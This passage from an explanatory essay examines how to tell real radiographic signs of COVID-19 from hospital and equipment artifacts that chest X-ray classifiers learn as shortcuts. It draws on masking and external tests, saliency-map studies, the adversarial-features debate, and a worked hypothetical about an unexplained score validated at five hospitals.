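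| Masking | Maguolo and Nanni: AUC of at least 0.92 with the centre covered | That the margins are enough, if the score falls to chance without the lungs | Some evidence of disease lies outside the mask | The lungs also carry the texture of the source |
| External testing | Ben Ahmed and colleagues: AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.38 | Reliance on cues found only in the training sources | New equipment or different labels can hide a real sign | Chest drains and bedside views occur at every hospital |
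| Same-hospital controls | Castiglioni and colleagues: AUC of 0.81 | The hospital as a cue, and the year if all images are from the same weeks | Matching patients by severity can remove part of the disease's effect | Wards, machines and patient position can still differ |
| Editing the image | DeGrave and colleagues: swapping text changed performance | Reliance on the edited cue, if the output stays the same | The edit may also alter the lungs | The same cue may survive elsewhere in the image |
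| Saliency maps | COVID-Net: marked regions mainly in the lungs | Very little without other evidence | A map can mark a tag that the model ignores | A cue spread across the image can produce a map centred on the lungs |
| Removing internal components | Muhumuza and Kalenzi: 10 of 200 predictions changed | That the model needs the component, if predictions stay the same | Removal may also damage the detection of disease | Other components may carry the same cue |

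Combining tests helps because each one misses different artifacts. Masking everything outside the lungs leaves source-specific texture inside them, but a classifier that relies on this texture usually does worse on images from other sources. A classifier that relies on chest drains can still do well on those images, as Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found, but researchers can detect the shortcut by comparing its performance on images with and without a drain.

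Some cues could go undetected by nearly every test in the table. A classifier that relied on patient position might still work at other hospitals, with same-hospital controls and on images cropped to the lungs. To detect this, researchers would have to suspect position and compare only images of patients in the same position. Every test in the table either checks for a particular cue or removes a particular group of cues, and nobody has a complete list of the cues a classifier might use.

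### Looking for a cue that nobody suspects

Saliency maps seem to avoid this problem, because a researcher can make one without naming a cue in advance. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting cues in hand radiographs, knee radiographs and photographs of dogs. The cues were a striped pattern, a blurred background, and a hospital tag on the hand radiographs of children who had not reached puberty.

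To check whether a network relied on a cue, the team added the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted a network as reliant if more than 85% of these predictions switched to the class associated with the cue, and as normal if fewer than 10% did. They could then test the maps on networks whose shortcuts they knew.

The maps could reveal the tag and the stripes when the researchers knew which cue to look for and used images that contained it, but they worked less well for the blur. On images without a planted cue, the maps did not reliably distinguish networks that relied on one from normal networks. Some maps also wrongly suggested that a normal network relied on a cue. The team then asked 200 people to judge whether dog breed classifiers were reliable, and none of the methods tested helped participants who had not been told about possible cues.

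*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes another way to score explanation methods and argues that some may be able to detect unknown cues. Both papers rely on artificial cues, so neither shows how well the methods would detect traces of a particular hospital's image processing.

A newer method can test for cues that people cannot see, provided someone already suspects the attribute behind them, such as hospital or sex, and has recorded it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) compares three networks: the one under test, one trained for the same task on balanced data, and one trained to predict the suspected attribute. The method ranks image regions by their importance to each network across a whole test set. If the tested network's ranking is closer to the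 attribute network's than the balanced network's is, the tested network may be using that attribute.

### Why a name does not settle the matter

People might hope to tell artifacts from signs of disease by whether anyone can describe them. A metal marker is obviously an artifact once someone points it out, while a subtle pattern across the lungs seems more like a sign of disease.

Many artifacts also have no name. Dack and Dai's network could still identify an image's source after they shuffled patches of the heart and lungs, and nobody has a word for the texture it used. Signs of disease can be named or unnamed too, since every accepted radiographic sign was once a pattern that nobody had described. The lack of an agreed description for the race signal therefore leaves its origin open.

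A description is useful because researchers can test it. Once they know a network responds to, say, the sharpness of the ribs, they can measure that sharpness, change it, and check whether it varies with the X-ray machine.

### Predictive features that people cannot see

Research on adversarial examples gives the best evidence that networks use real patterns invisible to people. An adversarial example is an image changed too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a network misclassify it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these changes often alter patterns that really do predict the label, though many researchers had seen the errors as flaws in the networks.

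They defined a feature f as useful if it agrees with the label y on average,

E[y × f(x)] ≥ ρ, where y is +1 or −1 and ρ is above zero

A useful feature is robust if it still agrees with the label after the worst small change an attacker could make to the image, and non-robust if such a change can destroy or reverse that agreement.

Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each photograph imperceptibly until a trained network assigned it to a different class, and then relabelled it with that class. A photograph of a cat might still look like a cat to a person but carry the label "dog". They trained new networks on these apparently mislabelled images and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

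When the new classes were chosen at random, the new network was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a second version, every class had a fixed substitute, so all the cats got the same wrong label. A network that learned what cats visibly look like would then mislabel them in the test, yet accuracy was still 43.7%. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) explains that the second version guards against the objection that the small changes in the first might have added a little visible information about the new class.

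So a pattern can be invisible to people and still predict the label on new images, which means invisibility is a bad reason to dismiss a claimed biomarker. This does not make any particular claim more likely to be true, because a feature's usefulness depends on the collection of images. By this definition, a feature that indicated only an image's source would be as useful as possible in the COVID-19 datasets of 2020 and useless within a single hospital.

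Engstrom and colleagues mention a similar case, a model that associates a green background with frogs. The background helps to classify photographs of frogs, but it isn't part of the frog. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) classifies some non-robust features as small patterns bound up with visible, meaningful ones, and others as artifacts of the dataset. Robustness doesn't separate signs of disease from artifacts either, since a large metal marker is an artifact and would survive any imperceptible change to the image.

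### Replies to Ilyas and colleagues

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) object in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that a truly useful feature should help under more than one method of training. They compared ordinary training on labels with three methods that learn from images without labels, such as filling in hidden patches. On CIFAR-10, networks that learned from robust features kept at least 79% of their usual accuracy under all four methods, while those that learned from non-robust features kept as little as 31%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are closer to shortcuts that work for one method of training.

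Other critics pointed out that some adversarial examples exploit only the flaws of one network. Engstrom and colleagues agree and say they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) propose a way to tell the two kinds apart. They train several copies of a network from different random starting points. If a change that causes an error in the original network also shifts the copies' predictions, it probably altered a pattern in the data; otherwise, it probably exploited a flaw in the original.

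The two kinds of adversarial example also differ in how they respond to random cropping, rotation and recolouring. Ordinary ones kept their false label 95% of the time, while about 86% of those designed not to fool other networks went back to their original label.

This suggests an easy first check on a possible biomarker: retraining the network several times to see whether the feature returns. A feature that doesn't return was probably a quirk of one network, but one that does may still be an artifact, because a hospital's image processing leaves a real pattern in the data that every copy trained on the same images can learn. Changing the training method may not remove the artifact either. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues compared foundation models trained in various ways, and the source of an image still influenced which radiographs the models treated as similar.

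### Artifacts that are useful to science

The philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in 2020 that the debate over adversarial examples had considered random noise and patterns inherent in the world but overlooked artifacts, which he defined as systematic patterns that arise when an instrument or processing method interacts with the world. His definition is broader than the one that covers markers and borders, because it includes patterns that the network itself creates.

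An artifact can be informative. A train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, and a listener unaware of the Doppler effect might think the horn itself had changed. Someone who understands the effect can use it to measure speed, as weather forecasters do. Buckner also describes the overshoot that appears when a sudden jump in a signal is approximated by a sum of smooth waves. The overshoot marks where the jump occurs but exaggerates its height, so it could help in timing a heartbeat but cause serious errors in setting a pacemaker's voltage.

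By the same reasoning, the look of a portable scanner's images might help a hospital predict which patients will need intensive care, without revealing anything about what the virus does to the lungs. Buckner advises finding out where a feature comes from before deciding whether to discard it. He suggests classifying the features that networks learn, identifying which conditions produce each kind, and checking whether different methods arrive at the same feature. For radiographs, the last check would need different machines and hospitals as well as different networks.

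He also takes seriously the possibility that some features are real but beyond human perception. Many animals have four types of colour receptor and can see contrasts in a bird's feathers that are real but invisible to most people.

Researchers often compare shortcut learning to Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to the people around him. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) describes the opposite case, in which a network succeeds by using features that generalise well but for which people have no concept. The network would then predict well from features that people don't understand, and it could not provide an explanation of them.

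A classifier could rely on a real sign of disease that nobody has named, as in Boge's case, so it would be a mistake to treat every unfamiliar feature as a shortcut. But a feature of chest radiographs that generalises well is not necessarily such a sign, because drains and bedside views generalise well too.

### A shortcut relative to which question?

Whether a cue is a shortcut depends partly on what the model is for. In a benchmark of medical questions about images, *MedQA-MM* (2026) treats a visible device as a possible shortcut if it gives away the answer without the intended medical reasoning, but as legitimate evidence if the question asks what the device is. A chest drain is legitimate evidence when the question is whether the patient has a drain, but a shortcut when the question is whether there is air around the lung.

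In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang examined 287 machine learning papers to see why researchers called a correlation spurious. A paper could give more than one reason. The most common, given in 44% of the papers, was that the correlation would not generalise. Other reasons were that it was irrelevant to the task (36%), that it could cause harm (28%) and that a person would not have used it (18%). Only 4% of the papers relied on a causal definition. Bell and Wang note that all four of the common reasons could apply to the metal marker in the three-hospital pneumonia study.

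Neither objection provides a suitable standard for judging a claimed biomarker. Requiring models to reason like people would rule out every such discovery, because a sign that nobody has named is by definition one that a person would not have used. Requiring only that the cue generalise would allow chest drains, which are a treatment rather than a sign of disease.

A causal standard is closer to what is needed. Müller and Berens describe shortcuts as cues that predict the label in training but are not causally related to the target task. This still needs some care, because a collapsed lung does cause doctors to insert a drain. What matters is the route by which the disease affects the image:

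disease → change in the body → image

disease → decision by staff → image

A feature can be called a biomarker only if it is linked to the disease by the first route. Drains, bedside machines and COVID-19 wards are linked to it by the second. A hospital's side marker is linked to it by neither route, only through where the patients happened to be.

A hospital that wants to predict how many intensive care beds it will need may reasonably use either route. But a team that says it has found a biomarker is making a factual claim that the feature comes from a change in the body.

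### An unnamed feature at five hospitals

Suppose a network computes a score, Z, from each chest radiograph, and nobody knows what Z measures. Researchers test Z on radiographs that several radiologists have read as clear, from five hospitals that supplied no training images. At each hospital, Z has an AUC of 0.70 for distinguishing patients who tested positive for COVID-19 from those who tested negative.

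This would be much better evidence than the teams had in 2020. The external tests make it unlikely that the classifier relies on a cue specific to the training hospitals, and the known signs of disease do not easily explain the result, because the radiologists saw none of them.

But the five hospitals may have the same habits. Suppose that each sends patients it strongly suspects of having COVID-19 to a separate ward with its own portable machine, and that 60% of the positive patients and 20% of the negative ones go there. A score that recognised only the portable machine would have an AUC of

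(1 + 0.60 − 0.20)/2 = 0.70

at all five hospitals.

Some invented probabilities show how much the five results should change one's mind. Suppose that before the tests there is a 60% chance that Z is an artifact of the training hospitals, a 30% chance that it reflects a habit common to hospitals, and a 10% chance that it is a new sign. If Z is an artifact of the training hospitals, it might happen to work at any one new hospital with a probability of 0.2, and at all five with a probability of 0.2⁵, or about 0.0003. Under either of the other explanations, it would work at all five with a probability of, say, 0.9. After the tests, the first explanation is practically eliminated, and the chances of a common habit and a new sign rise to 75% and 25%.

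Data from a sixth hospital with the same practices would barely change these figures. Telling a new sign of disease from an artifact of hospital practice requires evidence that we would expect from one but not the other.

The researchers could first test whether Z comes from the machine by X-raying some patients twice within a few minutes, in the same position, once on the ward's portable machine and once on the ordinary one. If Z changes with the machine, it is probably an artifact. If it stays the same for each patient, it probably reflects something in the body, though this could be a lasting trait, such as build, that is more common among people who catch the disease.

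Taking repeated radiographs of the same patients during their illness would help to rule out a lasting trait of the patient. A sign of COVID-19 should appear after infection and, unless it reflects permanent damage, fade as the patient recovers. Staff should take the images on a fixed schedule with the same machine, because they otherwise take more radiographs, and more of them at the bedside, when patients get worse.

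The next step is to link Z to pathology. Researchers could take CT scans on the same day and look for a change in the lungs that rises and falls with Z. The people reading the scans would not know the scores. Tissue samples would be more direct, but they come mostly from patients who have had surgery or died, so a link found there might not hold in mild cases. Without such a link, Z could be measuring an effect of treatment, such as extra fluid from a drip, which would also still appear when the patient was imaged on a different machine.

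Z also has to be specific enough to support the claim. The researchers should calculate it for patients with influenza, bacterial pneumonia and heart failure, and for radiographs taken before the pandemic, as Roberts and colleagues recommended. If Z is just as high in patients with influenza, it may be a new sign of inflamed lungs, which would still be a discovery but not a biomarker specific to COVID-19.

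Finally, the team should test Z prospectively. They would fix the network, threshold and analysis in advance, enrol every patient who arrives with symptoms, and take each radiograph before anyone knows the laboratory result. This would prevent staff from treating positive patients differently because of the test, but they might still act on their suspicions, so every patient should have the same kind of X-ray. Z would have to improve on a prediction made from age, symptoms and the radiologists' reading. An independent team should also replicate the result at hospitals with different practices.

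Z could pass all of these tests even if nobody could describe it in a way that a radiologist could use. That need not disqualify it, since doctors already rely on blood tests for substances they cannot see. But the makers of a blood test know which substance it measures and can check what interferes with it. Until somebody knew what Z measured in the image, a new detector or software update could change its meaning, so each hospital would have to check it again after such a change.
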